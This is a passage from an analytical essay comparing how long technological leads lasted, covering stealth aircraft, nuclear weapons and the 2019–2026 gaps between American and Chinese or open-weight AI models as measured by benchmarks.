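| Analysts cited by Sirrs | After September 2012 | Chinese production in 8 to 10 years | J-20, September 2017 | −36 to −60 or worse | at most 0.63 to 0.50 |

The 1984 assessment gave only an earliest date and was conditional on a Soviet programme, so it was technically correct. But anyone who planned around a Soviet stealth aircraft in the 1990s waited more than two decades longer. Gates also gave an earliest date, but the J-20 arrived before it. His forecast for 2025 was further off, since China had at least 200 J-20s by then, not the handful he predicted. He had an incentive to be optimistic, because he was defending his decision to stop buying the F-22. He also projected that the United States would have nearly 1,100 F-22s and F-35s by 2020, but it fell far short.

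He Weirong's forecast was the best of the group, and the shorter end of his range was almost exactly right. He had inside knowledge of the programme, and the first prototype flew 14 months after he spoke. American analysts lacked that knowledge, and some remained doubtful even after the prototypes appeared. Sirrs argued that glimpses of a prototype should not cause alarm and doubted that the aircraft would be up to date by the time China produced it. The estimate Sirrs cites fits the J-31, the other Chinese stealth fighter of the time, much better. Its descendant, the J-35, reached Chinese units about 13 years after the J-31 appeared.

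Brow calls Rich's guess "eerily spot-on", because Chinese and Russian air defences had become a serious threat to stealth aircraft about twenty years after Rich wrote. But Brow dates the end of the American advantage to 2002, only eight years after he wrote. Rich was writing about a new missile that France and Germany were trying to build, whereas the missile that shot down the F-117 in 1999 was a Soviet design from around 1960. American carelessness also helped the Serbs, since the F-117s had flown the same routes for days. One success did not mean that air defences could regularly stop stealth aircraft. Rich was too optimistic if the advantage ended with the first loss, but there is no agreed date for when air defences could reliably counter stealth.

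### The years when nobody was copying

China began work on the J-20 and Russia on the Su-57 in the early 2000s, according to Brow. The monopoly that these programmes ended was already more than half over, because the F-117 had entered service almost 20 years earlier. China took about 15 years to put its aircraft into service, and Russia took about 18.

Secrecy explains little of the early delay. The Soviets learned of the stealth programme from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week* by 1975, within a year of the first studies. Lockheed's project became top secret only in 1976. *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* (The National Interest) describes a 1988 memo in which the CIA concluded that the Soviets probably understood the American programmes well and had begun one of their own. One journalist, Bill Sweetman, wrote 40% of the Western press reports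 that Soviet writers on stealth cited.

The United States hid how well stealth worked. It did not tell even Britain about the F-117 until late 1985, and disclosed the aircraft publicly only in November 1988. Published guesses at the B-2's radar cross-section ran from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so the ranges these figures imply differ by a factor of 47, and the guesses were of very little use to Soviet planners. Sweetman thought other countries would have pushed much harder to develop stealth if they had known what the Americans were achieving, which may be true of the 1980s. But F-117s bombed Panama in December 1989, and in January 1991 they attacked Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War. They made up 2.5% of the attacking force that day and struck 31% of the targets. Secrecy about whether stealth worked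 cannot explain why rivals then took another decade to begin the aircraft they eventually fielded.

The collapse of the Soviet Union explains much of that decade in Russia's case. If the CIA was right in 1988, the Soviets had a programme under way just before their economy failed. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet military planners had recommended a pause in buying weapons until they could counter the new American ones, but the state fell apart first. Brow uses an index of each country's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, steel, energy and population. The Soviet share was 16 to 17% in the 1980s, more than the American share, and Russia's was 3% in 2007. The index is crude, and the Soviets scored high in the 1980s without producing a stealth aircraft, but the drop shows that Russia had far fewer resources for building one.

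China's delay has more to do with its choice of weapons than with any collapse. The Gulf War ended the Chinese view that an air force was mainly for defence, but China still put most of its effort into keeping American forces at a distance. Its planners looked for weapons that would let a technologically weaker side beat a stronger one, such as missiles that threaten the bases and ships from which aircraft fly. Stealth aircraft are of little use if they cannot take off or refuel near their targets.

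The Soviets had made a similar choice earlier. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, said in 1987 that the threat from American aircraft had already made them spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence. Most of that money went on defences against ordinary bombers, since few stealth aircraft existed yet. The spending left the Soviet Union with a huge radar network, which it preferred to improve rather than write off.

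Defenders could also use long-wave radar, which was cheaper than copying stealth technology. Ufimtsev's method applies to objects much larger than the radar's wavelength, and stealth shaping also works best on such objects. A three-metre tail fin is 100 wavelengths long for a radar that uses three-centimetre waves, but only one and a half for a radar that uses two-metre waves, so tilting the fin does much less to hide it from the second radar. Long-wave radars are too imprecise to guide a missile by themselves, but they can show where to point other sensors. The Serbian battery in 1999 had an old Soviet radar of this kind. Critics of the B-2 also suggested that radar aircraft flying above the bomber might spot it, according to Time's *The Stealth Bomber*.

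But countermeasures had limits. Mauro Gilli, a researcher on military technology, told Gady of The Diplomat that the weapons used to counter an expensive system are often far cheaper than the system. But he also pointed out that China went on to build costly fighters and aircraft carriers, which it would hardly have done if it thought missiles were enough. Missiles can keep an enemy away, but a country that wants to attack defended targets must also get past radars. China probably built the J-20 as much to make such attacks possible as to follow the American example.

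### Building one

After China and Russia decided to build stealth aircraft, cost and manufacturing difficulties slowed them down. In 1980 William Perry, who ran research at the Pentagon, guessed that stealth aircraft would cost about as much per pound as ordinary ones. Time later called the B-2 a $500 million weapon. After the United States cut its order from 132 bombers to 21, each cost about $2 billion, including its share of development costs. Few countries could afford a similar program, and even the United States could afford only a small fleet.

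Stealth aircraft demand very precise workmanship because their radar cross-section must be so small. A cross-section of 0.001 square metres corresponds to an area about three centimetres square, so a badly fitted panel or a raised screw can ruin it. Workers at Lockheed and Northrop had to meet unprecedented tolerances on surfaces that nobody had made before, and the absorbent coatings changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Both companies kept designers and production workers in the same building to solve these problems together. Westwick concludes that other countries have struggled to copy stealth because it is so difficult to manufacture, even though the principles are well known.

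China took about 15 years to develop a stealth fighter and bring it into service, while the United States took 19 years to get the F-22 from its first competitive contracts in 1986 to its first operational squadron. The United States was in less of a hurry after the Cold War ended. China had also seen the shape of a successful stealth fighter, and it used Russian engines until its own were ready. China also had stolen secrets, but these other advantages could explain its speed without them.

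American courts have heard several cases of espionage involving stealth technology. In December 1984 the FBI arrested Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer, for trying to sell stealth documents to agents he believed were Soviet. In 2010 a jury convicted Noshir Gowadia, who had worked on the B-2's engine system, of helping China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China who had stolen files on American military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35. A former Croatian military chief also claimed that Chinese agents had bought pieces of the F-117 that crashed in Serbia.

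None of these cases appears to have saved China many years on the J-20. Cavanagh's documents never reached Moscow, and Gowadia's nozzle was for a missile. The F-117 wreckage contained materials from the 1970s, and the aircraft's faceted shape has little in common with the J-20's. The hackers are the most plausible source of help, but their campaign began in 2008, about two years before the J-20's first flight, when its basic shape must have been largely settled. What they stole could have helped engineers improve its sensors, coatings and later versions. Gilli doubts that even complete designs would have saved much time because, as with jet engines, designs leave out much of what production requires.

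## What scholars found when they compared cases, 1995 to 2022

Espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two on the atomic bomb but did little for China's stealth fighter. Several scholars have compared cases like these to find out what makes a technology hard for a follower to obtain. They disagree about whether the main obstacle is skill, money, organisation or lack of interest, partly because they picked different cases and measured different things.

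### Skill that people cannot write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of bomb designers to argue that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if the designers stopped work and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

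Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly misjudged the job. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

An American experiment suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they worked only on paper, so they did not have to cast plutonium or make explosives that would squeeze it evenly, the steps at which MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect a beginner to fail.

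The dates of the first bomb tests suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge about weapon design did not delay the countries that followed the United States. Britain had scientists who had learned the work at Los Alamos, but it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union, which had only spies' reports. Soviet designers were ready by the time they had the plutonium. Tacit knowledge probably mattered more in making the plutonium, because the Soviets had to work out most of that process themselves.

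### Money, organisation and races

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offered a more general theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), using cases that ranged from aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons to suicide bombing. Adopting an innovation takes money and requires armed forces to change how they work. An innovation that is cheap and requires little change spreads quickly. If it is expensive, many rivals look for another way to restore the balance of power.

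Brow applied this theory to nuclear weapons and found that they cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, since a government can run an arsenal outside its normal military command. The theory also fits the Soviet decision to spend money on air defences instead of stealth aircraft. It is less useful for predicting how long a determined rival will take. The Soviets finished their atomic bomb in four years, although it was among the most expensive projects in Soviet history.

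Horowitz also thought that a technology usually starts to spread after a major public demonstration. Brow dates stealth's demonstration to 1991, when F-117s bombed Baghdad. China and Russia began their stealth fighters about ten years later, so the demonstration cannot have been enough by itself.

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how far ahead one project could get. He tabulated the years in which countries first reached six military and space milestones: fission bombs, fusion bombs, satellite launches, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles, and missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to reach each milestone, and the second followed the first within about five years.

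These gaps are short partly because Bostrom was looking at races, so his table includes only technologies that both superpowers badly wanted. It omits stealth aircraft, for example, which the Soviets did not race to build. The table is good evidence of how long a superpower takes to catch up when it tries hard, but a poor guide to how long a monopoly lasts when the rival may not try.

### Brow's three cases and the year 2002

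Brow compared early-warning radar, the atomic bomb and stealth on four variables: the political context, the scientific and industrial base, secrecy, and systemic integration. Systemic integration means fitting a technology into a strategy and combining it with other weapons. Brow ranked it first and an unstable political context second. Brow ranked industrial capacity lower because any serious competitor must already have it, and secrecy lower because it gains only a little time.

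Radar is an example of the advantage that integration can give. Christian Hülsmeyer had demonstrated a simple radar on the Rhine in 1904, and Germany was strong in both science and industry. But by 1940 Britain had linked its chain of radar stations to its fighter squadrons through one command system. Britain also kept the purpose of the stations so secret that the head of German air force intelligence did not list them as a threat before the Battle of Britain.

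Integration explains why Britain got more out of radar than Germany did, but it explains little about how long a monopoly lasts, because Germany had radar too. Similarly, combining stealth aircraft with precision-guided bombs made the aircraft far more effective but no harder to copy.

Brow's date of 2002 for the end of the American stealth advantage over all rivals also has a weak basis. Brow chose it because that was the year an American think tank published its first public papers on strategies for keeping American forces at a distance. Analysts may start writing about a threat years before or after an air defence can stop a stealth aircraft.

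A bigger problem is that Brow used different end points for different technologies. In Brow's count, the atomic advantage ended when the Soviets had their own bomb, but the stealth advantage ended when rivals could counter it. If stealth had been counted like the bomb, its advantage would have lasted until China's J-20 entered service in 2017. The bomb's advantage might not have ended at all under the standard used for stealth, because nobody has built a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

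Brow concludes that advantages are short when two great powers compete and longer when one dominates. But the atomic bomb is the main example of the first situation and stealth is the only example of the second, so there is no way to tell whether politics or technology made the difference. Stealth is also an imperfect example of an advantage under one dominant power, because the F-117 had been in service for eight years when the Soviet Union collapsed.

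### German battleships and Chinese fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, gave the fullest argument that weapons have become harder to copy. They disputed a common view among international relations scholars that a latecomer has an advantage because it can use the leader's research without paying for it.

The Gillis argue that this works only if the follower can fairly easily acquire the necessary factories, laboratories and skilled people, and if the leader's know-how reaches it. Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

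Problems increase faster than the number of parts, because any two parts may interfere with each other. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 possible pairs, while one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

Factories have also become more specialised. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Today the machines and skills used to build a fighter have few civilian uses. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

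Know-how has moved from individuals to large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring a rival only a small part of their combined knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

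The Gillis tested the argument on two rising powers. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906, had turbines and an all-big-gun main armament, and it made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany was poorly placed to respond. It had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. The head of the navy, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, had also obstructed German research on turbines.

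Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. By 1910 or 1911 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and six inches of German armour was about as effective as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot about equally well. The Gillis put the hit rate at 2.45% for British shells and 2.3% for German ones.

China had much greater advantages in copying the F-22. Its economy grew by about 3,100% between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's had grown by 88% between 1890 and 1916. It worked with Western aerospace companies, and its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. Yet the Gillis judged the J-20 of 2018 inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were not very stealthy, its engines could not sustain supersonic flight, and its software was probably behind.

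Copying does not seem to have made the J-20 much cheaper or faster to develop either. The Gillis put the saving at 14 to 20% per aircraft, but the prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. They also say both aircraft took about 20 years, counting the Chinese programme from the late 1990s. Brow counts it from the early 2000s, which gives about 15 years. These corrections weaken the claim that China gained almost nothing by going second, but the German and Chinese cases still differ greatly. Germany was three to five years behind, while China was 12 years behind with an aircraft that was probably worse.

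### Objections to the Gillis

The political scientist Robert Farley questioned whether the cases were comparable, because the *Dreadnought* combined technologies that mostly existed already, while stealth required new research. Germany may therefore have had the easier job. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and that several of its parts were very new. Warships had only begun to use turbines in the late 1890s, and the navy was still choosing between systems for aiming long-range guns in 1913. They added that the F-22 also improved on existing technology, since the F-117 was already stealthy.

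That answer is good for the *Dreadnought* but less convincing for the F-22. The F-22 improved on stealth technology that the United States already had and China did not. China had to learn how to make any stealth aircraft, whereas Germany was already building battleships when it set out to copy the *Dreadnought*.

Farley also argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Gillis had neglected export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade. Governments impose export controls because they do not expect the difficulty of copying a technology to protect it sufficiently. If laws kept machine tools and engine parts out of China, they may account for some of the delay that the Gillis attribute to complexity. China's engine troubles fit both explanations, because Western embargoes after 1989 coincided with the move to turbofans that were much harder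 to make.

Horowitz disagreed with the Gillis about what makes technologies difficult to adopt. The Gillis quote him as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and his theory puts more weight on cost and on changing the organisation that uses them. They had already argued over his theory, including how well it explains the spread of suicide bombing, in an exchange that H-Diplo/ISSF published. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh's response to the Gillis' article and the Gillis' reply.

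There is evidence for both positions. The histories of the Spey and WS-10 engines count heavily against the idea that hardware is easy to copy, but having the hardware may not be enough to use it well. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) reports a US Air Force analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe, who argues that American stealth worked because it was part of an integrated air campaign, and that China wrongly credits the technology itself. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) adds that Chinese pilots are behind American ones and that China last fought a war in 1979. If this is right, China has solved the Gillis' problem of copying hardware well enough to build the aircraft, but still has to solve some of Horowitz's problem of learning to use it effectively.

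### The Gillis' forecast in 2026

The Gillis predicted that rising powers would not be able to copy advanced weapons in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. They said explicitly that China was not bound to fail, but gave no date by which it would or would not catch up, so the error in their forecast cannot be measured in months.

Later events have partly contradicted the Gillis' view of Chinese engines. They thought these engines were unreliable because three of the four J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai airshow had gone back to Russian ones. In 2021 China showed J-20s with Chinese engines, and it has since produced them in large numbers. Janes' *Special Report* (2024) says that Beijing claims sustained supersonic flight and data fusion (combining information from many sensors) for the latest version, two capabilities the Gillis thought China lacked. No one has independently confirmed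 how well either works, and the engine that China originally planned for the J-20 may still not be in regular service.

China has also built far more J-20s than a reader of the article would have expected. Janes estimated that it had about 195 in June 2024, after adding more than 70 in 11 months. The Aviationist (2025) reported at least 300 by September 2025, based on the construction number on one aircraft. Balestrieri estimates roughly 500 in December 2026, compared with 187 F-22s ever built. Going from 300 to 500 in 15 months would require China to build about 160 a year, twice the rate Janes observed, so either production has sped up sharply or one of the counts is wrong. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute expects about 1,000 by 2030, according to Defence Security Asia's *China’s 1,000-Strong J-20 Fleet by 2030 Could End U.S. Air Dominance*.

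The narrow claim has therefore held up, since China took a long time and may still not have matched the F-22. But the Gillis presented the article as an explanation of lasting American superiority, and a planner who read it that way in 2019 would have been badly prepared for a fleet of several hundred J-20s.

### Forecasts of too many nuclear powers

American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did to build an atomic bomb, but they then overestimated how many other countries would follow. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

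By 1975 six countries had nuclear weapons, or seven counting Israel, which has never admitted to having them. In 2026 nine countries have them. If Kennedy's words are treated as a forecast of 15 nuclear powers by the start of 1975, the predicted date was at least 623 months too early, and the ratio of actual to predicted time is already above 5.

Kennedy did add "unless we are successful", so he was warning of what would happen without action. Governments then opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and the United States promised to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs. A warning that leads people to prevent the outcome should not count as an ordinary failed forecast.

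Moeed Yusuf reviewed decades of forecasts like Kennedy's in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Forecasters tended to count the countries that could build a bomb and assume that many of them would. Yusuf found that the most technically advanced countries were not necessarily the most likely to build one, and that a government's intentions mattered a great deal.

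Bleek's count of nuclear programmes supports this, because twice as many countries stopped before launching a weapons programme (14) as after launching one (seven). Some of the 14 may still have stopped because they expected the work to be too hard.

Both kinds of error came from misjudging how much governments wanted the bomb. People who expected a long American monopoly underestimated how much Stalin wanted it, while those who expected 20 nuclear powers overestimated how much other governments did.

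### Which causes go with a long monopoly

The table compares the five technologies by the causes that might have shortened or lengthened each monopoly or lead. Jet engines and cryptography each have two durations because each covers two very different cases.

| | Atomic bomb | Jet engines | Hydrogen bomb | Cryptography | Stealth aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly or lead | 4 years | 5 years or less (Nene); about 21 years or more (F-22's engine) | 3 years (two-stage bomb) | 3 years (RSA); 16 years (differential cryptanalysis) | 34 years |
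| Help from espionage | 1 to 2 years | Little for China | Little | None known | Little |
| Help from published science | Substantial | Substantial | Little | Little | Substantial |
| Independent rediscovery | In part | Yes, in Britain and Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sale or licence | No | Yes | No | No | Engines only |
| Public demonstration | 1945 | 1944 | 1952 | None | 1989 to 1991 |
| Tacit skill in manufacture | Moderate | Low for the Nene, high for turbofans | Moderate | Low | High |
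| Scarce physical inputs | Uranium | Alloys, later machine tools | Few | Few | Engines |
| Follower's effort | Very high from 1945 | High in the Soviet Union, uneven in China | High before the American test | A few academics | Low until about 2000 |

Published science is not associated with a shorter monopoly. The theory behind stealth was on sale in Moscow 21 years before the F-117 entered service, yet the stealth monopoly lasted longer than any other here. GCHQ's monopoly on RSA lasted only 40 months, although GCHQ had published nothing about it. Espionage does not predict a monopoly's length any better. Spies helped the Soviets most with the atomic bomb and little with the two-stage hydrogen bomb, yet the hydrogen bomb monopoly was a year shorter.

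Rolls-Royce sold jet engine technology to both the Soviet Union and China, with very different results. The Soviets were mass-producing the Nene about three years after buying engines without the manufacturing rights. China had the rights and the machinery for the Spey, but still needed nearly three decades to make it alone. A sale seems to help a great deal if the buyer can already make almost everything in the product, and much less otherwise.

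The two causes that best match how long the monopolies lasted are the follower's effort and the tacit skill needed in manufacture. Each monopoly consists of the time before the follower made a serious effort and the time it then needed to catch up. Stalin ordered his emergency programme five weeks after the first American test, so the Soviets spent nearly all of the atomic monopoly catching up. They were already working on fusion weapons when the Americans tested Mike. About 19 of the stealth monopoly's 34 years had passed before China and Russia began the aircraft they eventually fielded.

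Lack of effort therefore accounts for more than half of the length of the stealth monopoly. China then needed 15 years, still almost four times as long as the Soviets took to match the atomic bomb, and manufacturing difficulty is the most likely reason. China also had less reason to hurry than Stalin did, so weaker effort may explain some of those 15 years as well.

A follower needs little effort to catch up when there is nothing to manufacture. In cryptography, for example, a handful of academics rediscovered public-key encryption. But somebody still has to be interested in the problem, which is probably why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer.

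Five technologies are too few to prove any of this. The table lists eight possible causes. If each could only be present or absent, there would be 256 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them, so many different explanations could fit. Splitting jet engines and cryptography into two cases each adds comparisons, but the halves are not independent.

Several possible causes also varied together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When copying was slow and manufacture was hard, the follower was usually China and the date was after 1970. The quick copiers were mostly the Soviet Union under Stalin and his immediate successors, or Germany before 1914 if the Gillis' battleships count. Growing complexity could explain the difference, but so could China's late industrialisation, Western export controls or the lack of a dictator willing to put one weapon ahead of everything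 else. A better test would be a strong industrial power trying its hardest to copy a modern fighter. Japan in the 1980s and 1990s comes closest. The Gillis point out that its F-2 fighter cost at least twice as much as the American F-16 it was based on and was no better, though Japan had American help and no urgent need for the aircraft.

These technologies are also unusual because they are famous. Historians write more about monopolies that frightened a rival or surprised the experts than about leads that lasted a few weeks or inventions that nobody else wanted, so the well-known cases probably leave out many of the shortest and longest monopolies. Whoever grades a follower's effort or the difficulty of manufacture already knows how long the monopoly lasted, so it is tempting to call the slow cases difficult and the late starters uninterested.

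Bleek's list avoids part of this problem because it includes countries that considered the bomb and gave up. It can help show why some countries got the bomb and others did not. But because it covers only one technology, it can't show why stealth took so much longer to spread than the bomb.

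## Predicted and measured leads in AI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best language model in the world when the company released it in March 2023. A rival matched it within a year, but OpenAI and its competitors kept building better models. AI developers have leads more than monopolies. The first developer to reach a new level of ability has a small monopoly on it until another developer's model does as well. If a follower stays seven months behind the leader, each of these monopolies lasts seven months, even though the follower never catches up.

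According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### How to calculate a lag

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because the best models soon get nearly everything right, so testers combine many. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

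p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

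The lead in months is the follower's release date minus the date on which a leader's model first scored at least as high. The scores below come from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
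| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release and comes to 153 days, or five months.

The measured lag is sensitive to small errors in Kimi K2.6's score. Epoch's margin of error for that score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were 150.0, less than two points below the estimate, the model would only have matched GPT-5, and the lag would be 8.4 months, more than three months longer than measured.

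This calculation also covers only gaps that have already closed. It gives the age of the American model that Kimi K2.6 matched, but not how long GPT-5.5 will stay ahead of Chinese models. Nobody can measure that until a Chinese model catches up.

### One model, five lags

On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models, such as those in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, run only on servers the developer controls. In five comparisons, GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by between under two months and almost seven months.

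| Who measured it | What they tested | Closest American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | under 2 |
| yaroslavvb | A general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI | A simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models. The first and fourth rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The second row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the cyber tests for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

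Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On one set of school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. Nearly every good model solves nearly all of these problems, so the test cannot show a gap. On PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so no developer can have trained on the answers.

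Training to the test is harder to prove. A developer may deliberately train a model on tasks like those in a public benchmark, or may fail to filter the answers out of the training data. Either would make the model look better than it is on new work. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to before it saw any results. But DeepSeek may simply have picked tests on which its model did well, which would produce the same pattern without any training on the answers.

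SPAR (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own results averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. gleech raises the possibility that Chinese models perform less well on unfamiliar tasks, and cites one that did worse on new questions.

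Some choices by the testers make the gap look larger. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The comparisons also mostly leave out price. At list prices, a full run of UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A buyer could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model, which would make up for some of the difference in ability.

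### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and released smaller versions in stages. On 20 August it noted that several organisations had built the systems to train a model as large as the full version. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published a model of that size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

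GPT-3 took much longer to match. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and Ben Cottier's study *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) dates the first comparable downloadable model to May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers who applied. OpenAI had published most of its method for GPT-3. Cottier thought the main obstacles were the cost of compute and the scarcity of people who could run such a large training job.

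| Leader's model | First comparable open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's replication, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 |

At least one closed rival was quicker. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which many users judged at least as good as GPT-4, in March 2024, four months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

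The lead in the last row of the table surprised people most. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less compute, released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI's preview of o1. But it is debatable which releases to compare. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, only 46 days before R1. DeepSeek had also shown its own preview in November, 69 days after OpenAI's, and said that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests.

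R1's scores may also have made it look more useful than it was. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the Chinese models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay for. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but if they are broadly right, the lag in practical usefulness was longer than four months.

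### Three different gaps

The American lead over China and the lead of closed models over open-weight ones are different measures, but people often quote a number for one as if it described the other. The first is the time Chinese developers take to match American ones, whether or not either side publishes its models' parameters. The second is the time until anyone can download an equally good model, wherever it was made. Neither counts models that companies use internally and have not released.

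The first two gaps have nearly merged. Until 2024 Meta, an American company, made many of the best open-weight models, but Chinese companies now make most of them. China's best open model in April 2026, Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher in Epoch's index than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, one of the country's best closed models.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models starts in 2023, so it includes years when Chinese developers were further behind. The difference between the two averages therefore does not mean that open models are three months ahead of Chinese ones.

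A company can also create a gap by choice. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. Epoch scored the open model at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0, so OpenAI clearly knew how to build a better model than the one it gave away.

The gap between internal and public models is the hardest to measure, because outsiders usually learn of it afterwards. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released a version almost four months later. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dated its Gopher model to December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year.

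Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate of four months is too low because it excludes unreleased models. If the best closed developers hold models back for four months, an open model that is four months behind the best released model is eight months behind the best unreleased one. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the true American lead over China is longer than the lead measured from released models only if American companies hold their models back for longer.

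### Kimi K3

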